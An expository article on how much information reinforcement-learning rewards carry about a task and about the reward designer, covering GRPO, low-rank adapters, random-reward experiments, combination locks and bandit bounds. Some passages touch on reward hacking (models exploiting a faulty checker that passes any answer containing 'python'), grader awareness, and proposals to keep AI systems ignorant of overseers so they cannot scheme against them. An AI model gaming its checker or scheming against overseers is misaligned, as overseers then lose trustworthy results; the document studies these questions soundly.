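# How much a reward signal reveals about the objectives of whoever designed it

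## What a reward is and what it could reveal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score for it, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The method first became famous through programs that play arcade and board games. AI companies now use it to train language models to work as assistants, write code and do mathematics. This follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

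The designer of a reward, a person or an organization, has an objective and writes a scoring rule to achieve it. Because the scores depend on what the designer wants, anyone who saw enough of them could try to infer the objective. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, offers a way to measure how much they could infer.

### One question, one mark

In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert gives a simple example. A language model has to find the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out some reasoning and ends with a number. A short program extracts the number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The whole attempt, from question to score, is an episode. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. In a language model, this means the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word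 fragment, given the question and everything it has written so far.

Training has to turn such marks into changes in the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behavior. Suppose the model answers four times, with 77, 75, 77 and 58, and so earns 1, 0, 1 and 0. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, work through this very case and get adjusted rewards of 1, −1, 1 and −1. For each answer the training program then finds the direction in which to nudge the weights so that this answer becomes more likely, and multiplies that direction by the answer's adjusted reward:

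change in weights ∝ sum over answers of A × ∇ log π(y | x)

This formula is a policy gradient. Here x is the question, y is an answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, A is the adjusted reward, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the policy to make the answer more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the formula as the product of this direction and how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

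The reward comes once, at the end of an answer, and every word fragment in the answer gets the same credit, so a solution that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel is rewarded as much as a sound one. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) formalizes this arrangement. The learner goes through a whole sequence of situations and actions, receives a single 0 or 1, and has to discover a hidden list of numbers that weight the features of the sequence. A single reward can discard a lot of information. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes research agents that work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes and leave detailed logs of their tool calls and errors, which training then reduces to one number.

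### How many bits a mark can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Most marks are more lopsided than that. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry many and expected ones carry few. Entropy is the average over the outcomes. For a pass/fail mark with pass rate p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

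| Pass rate | Bits in a pass | Bits in a fail | Entropy (average bits per mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

When a learner passes 1% of the time, each pass is very informative, but 99 marks in 100 are expected failures, so ten thousand marks carry at most about 808 bits in total. A learner that passes 99% of the time gets equally little, because the information per mark is symmetrical around a 50% pass rate.

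Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based a training method on this curve in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. When most attempts at a task failed, they restarted the model partway through one of its own successful attempts, and when most passed, they restarted it partway through a failed one. Both kinds of restart bring the pass rate closer to 50%. On a benchmark of real software repairs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the ordinary method's best score in about half the time. Some of the speedup came from not regenerating the replayed portions, so it can't all be attributed to the extra bits.

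Entropy is only a ceiling, because a mark can be unpredictable without being about anything. Mutual information measures the part that is about something in particular. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a tutorial from the AI company DeepMind, define it as the entropy of one thing minus the entropy that remains once the other is known:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

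The mutual information between X and Y is H(X) if Y determines X completely, and zero if the two are independent. In an extreme case, Mao and colleagues trained language models on rewards from fair coin flips, so each reward had one bit of entropy but zero mutual information with whether the answer was correct. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* attributes 5.3 million bits to the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That figure is therefore an upper limit, and it doesn't show what the bits were about.

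### What the bits could be about

A reward most directly reveals the rule for scoring well, which is often more particular than it looks. In the arithmetic experiments of Mao and colleagues, one checker accepts the last number in a response if there is no better candidate, while a stricter one requires the answer on its own line after a set marker. A correct answer written in running text passes the first checker and fails the second, so the difference in scores gives information about the checker.

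The objective is what the designer actually wants, and the same rule can suit different objectives. A designer might check for 77 because they want a good arithmetic tutor, a high score on a public test, or careful reasoning in general, with arithmetic as an easy place to start. A proxy reward is one that stands in for an objective that is hard to score directly. Most of what follows is about how loosely a proxy reward can match its objective.

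A reward could also reveal what its designer knows, what mistakes they made, and even who they are. Suppose the answer key for the primes question gave 78. A model that kept failing with 77 and then passed with 78 would have evidence that whoever wrote the key had counted 1 as a prime. Nobody intended to reveal this mistake, and it isn't part of the objective or, in any useful sense, the task.

The objective and the designer's errors affect the rewards only through the rule, so the data-processing inequality applies. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Once the tasks are fixed, the rewards can therefore reveal no more about the objective than the rule itself would.

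A small addition to the tutorial's first example separates information about the world from information about the designer. A learner faces several coins, each with an unknown bias, and picks one to toss on every turn. The addition is that the designer rewards one face, heads or tails, without announcing which. Seeing whether the first toss is rewarded tells the learner which face the designer chose, which is one bit of information about the designer. Later tosses still give information about the coins but none about the designer, because the learner can already predict each reward from the face that comes up.

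Mao and colleagues point out that a well-posed mathematics problem determines its answer, so the answer has zero entropy once the question is known. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would therefore learn no mathematics from a mark, and anything that surprised it would be about the checker. Real models have limited computing power, and for a weak one the marks mostly separate its good answers from its bad ones. For a model that gets nearly everything right, marks carry few bits, but an unexpected fail on a problem it has solved is more likely to point to the answer key, the format or the person who wrote them. As the learner improves, the same reward can thus shift from giving information about the task to giving information about the designer.

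### From the signal to the weights, and from the weights to a designer

Some of the information in a reward signal may never reach the trained system. In policy-gradient training, the model does not receive its reward as input. The training program uses the reward to change the weights, and any information the program discards is lost to the model. GRPO discards a good deal, because if all the attempts at a question pass, or all fail, every adjusted reward is zero and the group contributes nothing. With eight attempts per question, by the formula that Zhu and colleagues give, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 57% at 10%, and 8% at 1%.

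Lu and colleagues make the same distinction for all learners. They separate the history, which is everything that has happened to the learner, from what they call the epistemic state, which is what the learner retains about its environment. In their example, an agent plays arcade games from the screen image. The video could reveal a great deal about the game, but the agent is built to keep an estimate of how much each move is worth and discards most of the rest.

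A designer's judgment can enter the final weights through selection as well as through rewards, for example when the designer trains several copies and keeps the best. Mao and colleagues prove that a choice among N finished runs conveys at most log₂ N bits, so picking the best of eight adds at most three. They also warn that a few bits from any source can have a large effect, since a single bit can decide between a perfect model and a poor one.

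Learning a rule is also different from representing it as somebody's rule. A model trained against the strict checker will come to put its answers on a separate line. The weights store that habit, and an outsider who studied them could infer that a checker had required it. The model may still have no internal representation of a program that will read the line, or of a person who wrote the program. A model has grader awareness if it represents, in words or only internally, that its output will be scored. This is hard to test for. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. Mao and colleagues describe two long-standing worries about probes: a probe may learn the property from its own training examples, and a network may encode a property that it never uses.

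### Task information and reward information

Rewards never come alone. The learner also gets tasks, and a set of tasks can give away a great deal about its author before anyone has marked anything. Write G for the designer's objective, T for the tasks, and R for the rewards together with the answers they score. The chain rule for mutual information, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* sets out in general form, splits the total in two:

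I(G; T, R) = I(G; T) + I(G; R | T)

The left side is the total information that the tasks and rewards together give about the objective. I(G; T) is the information from the tasks alone, and I(G; R | T) is what the rewards add for someone who already knows the tasks.

To illustrate the two terms, suppose there are four equally likely objectives: correct sums, correct sums with clear working, programs that run, and programs that run and are easy to read. Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits. If the tasks are arithmetic questions, they rule out both programming objectives, so I(G; T) is 1 bit. The other bit has to come from the rewards. If a designer who cares about clear working marks down bare answers, the mark on one bare correct answer distinguishes the two remaining objectives, and I(G; R | T) is 1 bit. But clear working is hard to score automatically. If the designer checks only the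 final number instead, both objectives produce identical marks on every possible answer, and I(G; R | T) is zero however long training lasts. Each mark may still have an entropy of one bit, but it only shows whether the sum is correct.

Conditioning on the tasks matters because a string of ones and zeros may reveal nothing by itself, but alongside the questions and answers it reveals which answers the designer favors. If a model's pretraining text described how companies train chatbots, the model does not start out treating the four objectives as equally likely, and the two terms measure only what the tasks and rewards add to what it learned from that text.

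The coin-flip experiments show that training can change a model's behavior a lot even when the rewards carry no information. Mao and colleagues trained successive snapshots of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems with random rewards. One snapshot, which began at 13.5% accuracy, gained 26.8 percentage points on average, and four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, and the average change was negative at some later snapshots. To find out where the gains came from, they took another snapshot, at 20.5%, and replaced the arithmetic questions with random fragments of text. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best run reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every evaluation stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The rewards were equally uninformative in both conditions, so the difference came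 from the prompt, acting on abilities the model already had. A large change in behavior after training is therefore poor evidence that the rewards conveyed much.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a 2026 essay, argues that pretraining gives a model a huge number of bits, most of them about incidental details of wording, while reinforcement learning gives it very few, all of them about how to succeed at the task. That would explain why a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning can transform a strong model but cannot teach a language from scratch. In a footnote, the essay assumes that the reward matches what the designer wants. Without that assumption, the bits are about how to score well on the reward, which is only a proxy for what the designer wants.

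The distinction between the two terms matters in practice because some proposals for safer AI would keep a system ignorant of people and of its own training, in the hope that a system that knows nothing about its overseers cannot scheme against them. Designers can remove human affairs from the pretraining text and pick tasks that mention nobody. The reward is harder to deal with because it steers training only if it varies with behavior according to the designer's rule, and that variation carries information about the rule. Random rewards would reveal nothing about the rule, but they also wouldn't steer the system in any particular direction. These proposals therefore depend on how much the reward also reveals about the objective and the people who hold it.

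## Right-or-wrong marks on mathematics problems

Mathematics problems with checkable answers are the simplest case for measuring how much a reward signal reveals, because a program marks each answer right or wrong and researchers often publish how many marks a training run used. Most open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, learned partly from marks like these.

### How little room the marks need

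Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems and sampled 32 answers to each. A right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit, so the whole run could supply at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The researchers wanted to know how much of the network must be free to change during training to absorb that much information.

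Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the network has a matrix of weights W, the adapted network uses

W′ = W + γBA

Here A and B are narrow matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 8,192 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. A rank-1 adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and it reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. *Tina*, a separate paper on small reasoning models, also supports this, reporting that adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced results competitive with other reinforcement learning on the same base model.

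Thinking Machines expected the match because of how a policy gradient works. The direction in which an answer moves the weights depends on the model and the answer, both of which exist before any marking. Only the adjusted reward depends on the scoring rule, so

I(update; rule | history) ≤ H(adjusted reward)

A policy-gradient update may consist of millions of numbers, but the checker supplies only one factor in it. A learner that also trained itself to predict what it observes could learn more from each episode.

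The match is weaker evidence than it looks about how much information the model took in. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a rank-1 adapter can hold some 6 million bits, nearly twenty times the ceiling. It would have matched full fine-tuning even if the marks had conveyed only fifty bits. Enough capacity doesn't guarantee a match, though, since adapters attached only to the network's attention layers did worse than adapters on its other main kind of layer. Thinking Machines also predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That model was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, so its marks come to at most about 0.66 megabytes.

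Much smaller adapters do limit what a model can have retained. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) combined the main directions already present in the weight matrices with fixed random matrices, and trained only 13 multipliers of 16 bits each. Given the base model and the random matrices, everything the run changed fits in 26 bytes, the size of the phrase "mark only the final answer" in plain text. The trained model therefore retained at most 208 bits, out of as many as 90,000 that the marks could have supplied. Picking the best of seven learning rates adds at most three more. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

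Some of that gain may come from how Morris and colleagues measured the starting point. In their second set of experiments, which used a different setup, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the score by 9.8 points, compared with 14.9 for full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for equal performance, which fits the idea that the rest of the ability was in place before training on the marks.

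### Counting the bits in a group of answers

People also use ceilings other than one bit per answer. The four answers to the primes question (77, 75, 77 and 58, marked 1, 0, 1 and 0) show how these other ceilings arise.

Four pass/fail marks can form 16 patterns, so they carry at most 4 bits, whatever rule the checker uses. GRPO gives a pass a larger value when few other answers in the group passed, so one adjusted reward can take more than two values. This doesn't raise the limit, because the program computes all the adjusted rewards from the same four marks.

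The limit is lower if the checker accepts exactly one number and the learner is unsure only which number that is. The group contains three different answers, 77, 75 and 58, and at most one of them is right. That leaves four possible patterns of marks, which carry at most 2 bits. In general, the marks on K answers with M different values carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits, which is never more than log₂(K + 1) because M can't exceed K. For 16 answers, the limit is 4.1 bits instead of 16. This lower limit doesn't apply if the learner is also unsure about the required format, because two answers of 77 could then get different marks. It also doesn't apply to programming tasks, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

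The expression log₂(K + 1) also appears for an unrelated reason, as the limit on what a learner could find out from the *number* of passes alone, since that number lies between 0 and K. If the learner knew only that two out of four answers had passed, there would be six possible patterns, and it would not know which answers to reinforce. With 16 independent attempts at a 50% pass rate, the number of passes carries about 3 bits and the full pattern carries 16. A policy gradient uses the full pattern, so a limit based on the number of passes is too low for it.

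A limit of log₂ of the batch size applies to a learner that finds out only which single attempt in the batch was best. It is easy to read this limit into Thinking Machines' derivation, which contains the term log(B), but B there is the number of values that the adjusted reward can take. For the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run the different signals give very different totals:

| What the learner receives | Most bits per step | Most bits over 10,400 steps |
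|---|---|---|
| Every mark, any pass/fail checker | 512 | 5.3 million |
| Every mark, one acceptable answer per question | 131 | 1.4 million |
| Only the number of passes per question | 131 | 1.4 million |
| Only the best attempt out of 512 | 9 | 94,000 |

For mathematics with a reliable checker, the limit that assumes one acceptable answer is the most realistic. It lowers the figure for the Llama run from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

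### How the total grows, and why it slows

By the chain rule, each new mark in a run adds only the information that the earlier marks, the question and the answer left uncertain. The total is therefore at most the sum of the entropies H(p), where p is the model's pass rate at the time of each mark. Suppose a model gets 100,000 marks while it passes 10% of the time, another 100,000 at 50%, and a final 100,000 at 95%. The three stages supply at most 47,000, 100,000 and 29,000 bits. The last stage takes as much computing as the middle one, but its maximum is less than a third as large.

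An average pass rate can also hide a loss of information. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half, its pass rate is 50%, but anyone who knows which problem it is facing can predict the mark, so the marks give them no information. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic marking, note that groups with identical marks are common even when the checker is correct. Similarly, once the marks have settled the answer to a question, asking it again reveals nothing more about the answer, although it may still help a model that hasn't learned to produce that answer reliably.

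When a model is unlikely to solve a problem, marking its attempt right or wrong conveys much less information than showing it the answer. If the model gives the right answer probability p, seeing that answer conveys log₂(1/p) bits, while a mark on the model's own attempt conveys H(p) bits on average, where H is the binary entropy function.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing it | Average bits from a mark |
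|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

A mark can't reveal more about the answer than the answer itself does. Above a 50% pass rate, the formulas seem to give the mark more information, but only because log₂(1/p) leaves out the cases where the model's favorite answer is wrong. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, as scaling laws suggest, then a model that learned from marks alone would spend most of its training at pass rates so low that marks reveal almost nothing. Pretraining therefore has to raise the pass rate before marks become useful.

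In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a model receives per token (word fragment) in reinforcement learning and in pretraining. He assumed that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, so a right-or-wrong mark provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, or less than 1 bit per million. A token of pretraining text provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the model already predicts most text well. To check the last figure, Ord divided the storage in GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens in its training data and again got about 3 bits.

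Ord warns that these are upper limits a model may not reach, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment. The ratio still matters for what a model could know about its designer. Late in pretraining, a 1,000-token web page about how companies grade their models can carry 3,000 bits. To get as many from marks, a model would have to generate at least 30 million tokens of attempts. Most of the page's bits concern its wording, but very few are needed to convey that companies reward correct answers.

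### What the marks are about

Suppose a learner begins with a thousand equally likely ideas of what the checker wants: correct answers, long answers, answers that contain computer code, and so on. Singling out one of them takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. However long the run lasts, the marks can't reveal more than 10 bits about which idea is right, because

I(general rule; all marks) ≤ H(general rule)

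If the designer could have any of a million objectives, the marks can reveal at most 20 bits of information about which one it is. The other 50,000 or so bits that the marks could provide in the Llama run must be about other things, mainly which answers and methods work on which problems.

The few bits of information about the checker's general rule can also arrive early. If a perfectly formatted wrong answer fails, the checker isn't looking only at format, and if a short correct answer passes, it isn't rewarding length. A capable reader could work out within a few dozen marks that the checker rewards correct answers. After that, this rule predicts nearly everything about the marks that doesn't depend on the mathematics.

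Training can teach a model a simple rule quickly. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, whenever its answer contained the word "python". The model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to a standard test, and after 20 training steps more than 99% of its answers contained code. At a 99% pass rate, a mark carries 0.08 bits of information, so the marks after step 20 carried little information.

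Real checkers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, and these errors are a further source of information. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct and had most often been rejected for unexpected language, formatting or notation. Another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true value was 10,000 or more. Such errors can still supply bits of information late in a training run, because each appears only on certain problems. The model can also learn to exploit them. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, reported in the survey, a checker that wrongly passed any answer containing "python" reduced the model's real accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

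A quirk of this kind is evidence about the checker, and sometimes about how careful its author was. It is much weaker evidence about the designer's objective, because designers with different aims can use the same marking software.

### The case for a few well-aimed bits

The main objection to bit counts is that the few bits in marks are highly relevant to the task. Morris and colleagues explain how training could exploit this. When a model answers the same question many times, the features that help it succeed correlate with passing marks and the incidental ones don't, so over many samples the useful features accumulate and the rest cancel out. Supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate given solutions, lacks this contrast, so it has to store the useful and irrelevant parts of a solution together.

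Their experiments support this. With 13 trainable parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83% on GSM8K after supervised training and 91% after reinforcement learning. With 120 parameters, it scored 84% and 95%. The supervised runs imitated solutions that the model had not written, so the source of the text may account for some of the gap.

This is a good reason not to use bit counts to forecast how much a model will improve. It doesn't raise the limit on what marks can reveal about a designer, and if nearly every bit is about solving the problem, few are left for anything else. But it does show that a small count doesn't guarantee that the objective stays hidden. Twenty bits are enough to single out one objective among a million, if the marks depend on which objective the designer has. Marks on mathematics reveal little about the designer's objective because they would be the same under almost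 any objective.

### Gains from random marks

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin flip deciding whether each answer got a 1 or a 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when the marks were correct. Accuracy also rose, though more slowly, when each answer had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 1, which gives each mark an entropy of about 0.01 bits. Accuracy did not change when the chance was zero.

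Mao and colleagues prove that when marks are random, replacing the checker with any other, even one that prefers wrong answers, would not change the probability of any possible training run. The improvement must therefore come from the model, the questions, the training method or the way the researchers measured accuracy, and there is evidence for each.

To explain the gain from random marks, Shao and colleagues point to a habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. The model writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are right far more often when they include code. Under random marks, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 95%. Making the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, enough to match most of the gain from random marks. Random marks gave Llama and OLMo models little improvement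 or made them worse.

They suspected that clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, was amplifying the habit. Clipping caps how much one update can raise a token's probability. The cap is proportional to the token's current probability, so likely tokens can gain more than unlikely ones. When they turned clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, although results varied a lot between runs. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, however, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that runs on the same model often improved without clipping and that the cap affected fewer than 0.2% of tokens, which makes clipping a doubtful explanation.

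Chen and colleagues propose that random marks do less "damage" to stronger models, measuring damage by how much reward the marks divert from correct answers. But by their formula, the average damage equals the whole signal that correct marks would have given, so a strong model loses less because it had less to gain from marking. This may explain why its training is smoother, but not why it improves.

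Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains on MATH-500 and traced them to memorization. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after its release, the Qwen model completed no problems this way. Trained on newly generated arithmetic, it improved steadily only when the marks were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the layers that switch a model from reasoning to recall, but it assumes part of what it needs to prove by treating every problem whose answer changes from wrong to right as leaked.

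Memory can't be the full explanation, since Mao and colleagues got large gains on synthetic arithmetic at three of the twelve snapshots they tested from the second stage of OLMo-2's training. They also gave two snapshots identical answers with identical random marks. One, from the end of the first stage, never finished above 14%. The other, from slightly later, started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run. Since the answers and marks were the same, the difference came from what each snapshot could already do.

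Weak baselines inflate some of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that, to count as improved reasoning, gains should at least exceed what better prompting alone achieves. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowers the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, so much of its apparent progress only restored the accuracy it has without that format. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

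Correct marks give a model information that random ones don't, and the difference in improvement is largest where the model has no existing habit it can use. At the end of OLMo-2's first training stage, Mao and colleagues measured an average gain of 79.5 points from correct marks and 4.3 from random ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the difference was only 7.7 points. To find out how much of a model's improvement came from information in the marks, a designer therefore needs a second run with random ones.

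## Combination locks and hidden automata

The models in the mathematics experiments could already solve many of the problems before anyone marked their answers. A learner without that ability has to work out what to do from the rewards alone, which can be slow. A combination lock is the simplest example.

### Guessing a code

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Each guess has two possible results, open or shut, and could supply up to one bit, but it usually supplies far less because it almost always fails. The first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the entropy of its result is about 0.0015 bits. If it fails, it rules out one code and supplies only 0.00014 bits. After 5,000 failures in a row, 5,000 codes remain, so those failures have supplied one bit in total. If the next guess opens the lock, it supplies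 the other 12.3 bits. Opening the lock takes about 5,000 tries on average.

A learner would find the code much faster if the signal, still with only two values, gave more information per guess. If a light showed whether the code was higher than the guess, each result could carry close to one bit, and 14 guesses would always be enough. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, a learner could set the dials one at a time and would need about 22 tries.

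With A possible actions at each of H steps, there are A^H sequences. If only one of them earns a reward, and only at the end, identifying it takes H log₂ A bits and about A^H/2 attempts. For two actions and 20 steps, that is 20 bits and about 524,000 attempts. Ten more steps add ten bits but multiply the attempts by 1,024. In a small test in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, a network that had to guess one value out of 10, 100 or 500 needed 19, 129 and 599 episodes with right-or-wrong rewards, and two when it saw the answer.

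*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a lock can be easy if the learner can see when it has left the correct path, because one wrong step then eliminates every code that begins with the same steps. The thesis therefore builds a harder lock in which the states on the right and wrong paths look alike, and the learner can tell them apart only by whether the final reward comes three-quarters of the time or half the time. Starting partway through an episode, which helped the software-repair model of Zhu and colleagues, doesn't always help. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) describes a lock that repeats one key in every block of the episode, and shows that even a learner that can start from later states cannot recover the key one digit at a time.

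Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, study tasks in which the learner cannot see the true state. In the worst case, the number of episodes such tasks require grows exponentially with their length. The hard cases are those in which the observations give no useful information about the state. Liu and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of episodes is enough when the observations reveal at least a little about the state.

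*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* proves that a learner can do well with a single pass-or-fail mark per episode if the chance of a pass rises smoothly with a weighted sum of the episode's features. The learner's regret, its total shortfall against the best policy, then grows at most polynomially with episode length. An almost-right attempt passes more often than a bad one, so every mark gives some evidence about the weights. However, the bound on regret includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. A combination lock corresponds to very large weights, because its pass rate jumps from zero to one at the last correct digit, so the bound is of little use for locks.

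### Choosing the best of several noisy options

When rewards are noisy, as they often are, even trying every option once is not enough. Suppose a learner must determine whether an option passes 50% or 60% of the time, and both rates are equally likely beforehand. Each pass/fail result has nearly one bit of entropy, but most of that is noise, and its mutual information with the true pass rate is only 0.0073 bits. To be right 95% of the time, the learner needs at least 1 − H(0.05), or 0.71 bits, of information, which takes at least 98 results.

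| Pass rates to tell apart | Bits per mark about which is true | Fewest marks for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.0073 | 98 |
| 50% and 51% | 0.000072 | 9,900 |
| 50% and 50.1% | 0.00000072 | 990,000 |

For small gaps near a 50% pass rate, each mark gives about 0.72Δ² bits of information, where Δ is the gap between the two pass rates. A gap one-tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as many marks to give the same information.

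The standard lower bound for several options has the same form. *Open Problem* (2016) credits it to Mannor and Tsitsiklis, who showed in 2004 that any method that picks the best option with error probability at most δ needs, on average, at least

samples ≥ constant × ln(1/δ) × sum over the other options of 1/Δᵢ²

Here Δᵢ is how far option i falls short of the best. Suppose the best of ten options passes 60% of the time and the other nine pass 50%. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,700 samples times the constant. If the other nine pass 59% of the time, the bound is about 270,000 samples times the constant. In both cases, identifying the best option provides only 3.3 bits of information.

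The sum of inverse squared gaps is a simplified version of a bound that *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) derives from how distinguishable the options' reward distributions are. Garivier (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, characterizes exactly how many samples are needed when δ is small, and gives a method that achieves this number by estimating the best proportions in which to sample the options.

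### Trading reward for information

These bounds count samples, but a learner usually also cares about the reward it loses while it is learning. In 2016, Russo and Van Roy introduced the information ratio to connect the two:

Γ = (expected reward lost on this step)² / (bits gained on this step about the learning target)

The learning target is whatever the learner is trying to find out, such as which option is best. A low ratio means that the learner pays little for each bit. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* uses the ratio to limit the total reward lost over T steps, compared with always acting on the target:

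total reward lost ≤ √(bits needed to learn the target × sum of Γ over the T steps)

Thompson sampling, one method the tutorial analyzes, draws one plausible version of the environment from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. With A unrelated options and rewards between 0 and 1, its ratio never exceeds about 0.35A. For ten options, the formula limits the total loss to about 340 over 10,000 steps and 3,400 over a million, so the limit on the average loss per step falls by a factor of ten.

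On the four-digit lock, the first guess loses nearly the whole reward of 1 and gains 0.0015 bits, so the ratio of reward lost to information gained is about 680. With the light that shows whether the code is higher than the guess, a guess in the middle loses just as much reward but gains about one bit, so the ratio is about 1.

A learner can aim to identify the first option within some margin of the best, rather than the whole environment. If it collected every bit it could, it would spend its time on details that don't affect its reward, because the amount of information in a fact doesn't measure how much the fact matters. The tutorial cites Howard's 1966 observation that if losing all one's money and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information. If options are independent draws from one distribution and one in ten falls within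 the margin, identifying the first one that does takes at most 4.8 bits, even with a million options. This doesn't help with the lock, since no other code is nearly as good as the right one.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply the same idea to tasks with many steps. They imagine an agent that plays many games at once with the same moves, where the first game is worth up to 1 point, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3, and so on. An agent using Thompson sampling keeps trying to learn every game. Before each episode, their algorithm instead finds the simplest description of the environment that predicts rewards well enough for planning, and the agent tries to learn only that.

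An action that gives no reward can also provide information. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a problem in which one of a hundred million options gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 1/2. An extra action gives 0 but has a 1% chance of showing which option is best. Over 10,000 steps, a learner who tried the options one at a time would almost certainly never find the best one, while a learner who kept taking the extra action would need about 100 steps. In this example, the rewards play almost no part in revealing the best policy.

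The learner's target affects how much a reward reveals about its designer, because it limits what the learner has reason to find out. An agent that aims for a good enough action can stop collecting information once it has one, even if many different scoring rules would still fit everything it has seen.

### How much the starting model already knows

Language models don't guess uniformly, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how much their starting point matters. In their setting, a question has one correct answer of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities, and the reward is 1 only if the whole answer is right. The learner trains the last layer of a model whose other layers stay fixed. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of reward queries needed to bring the error down to ε is, leaving out logarithmic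 factors, about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. A model that guesses uniformly has α = 1/k^N, so the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

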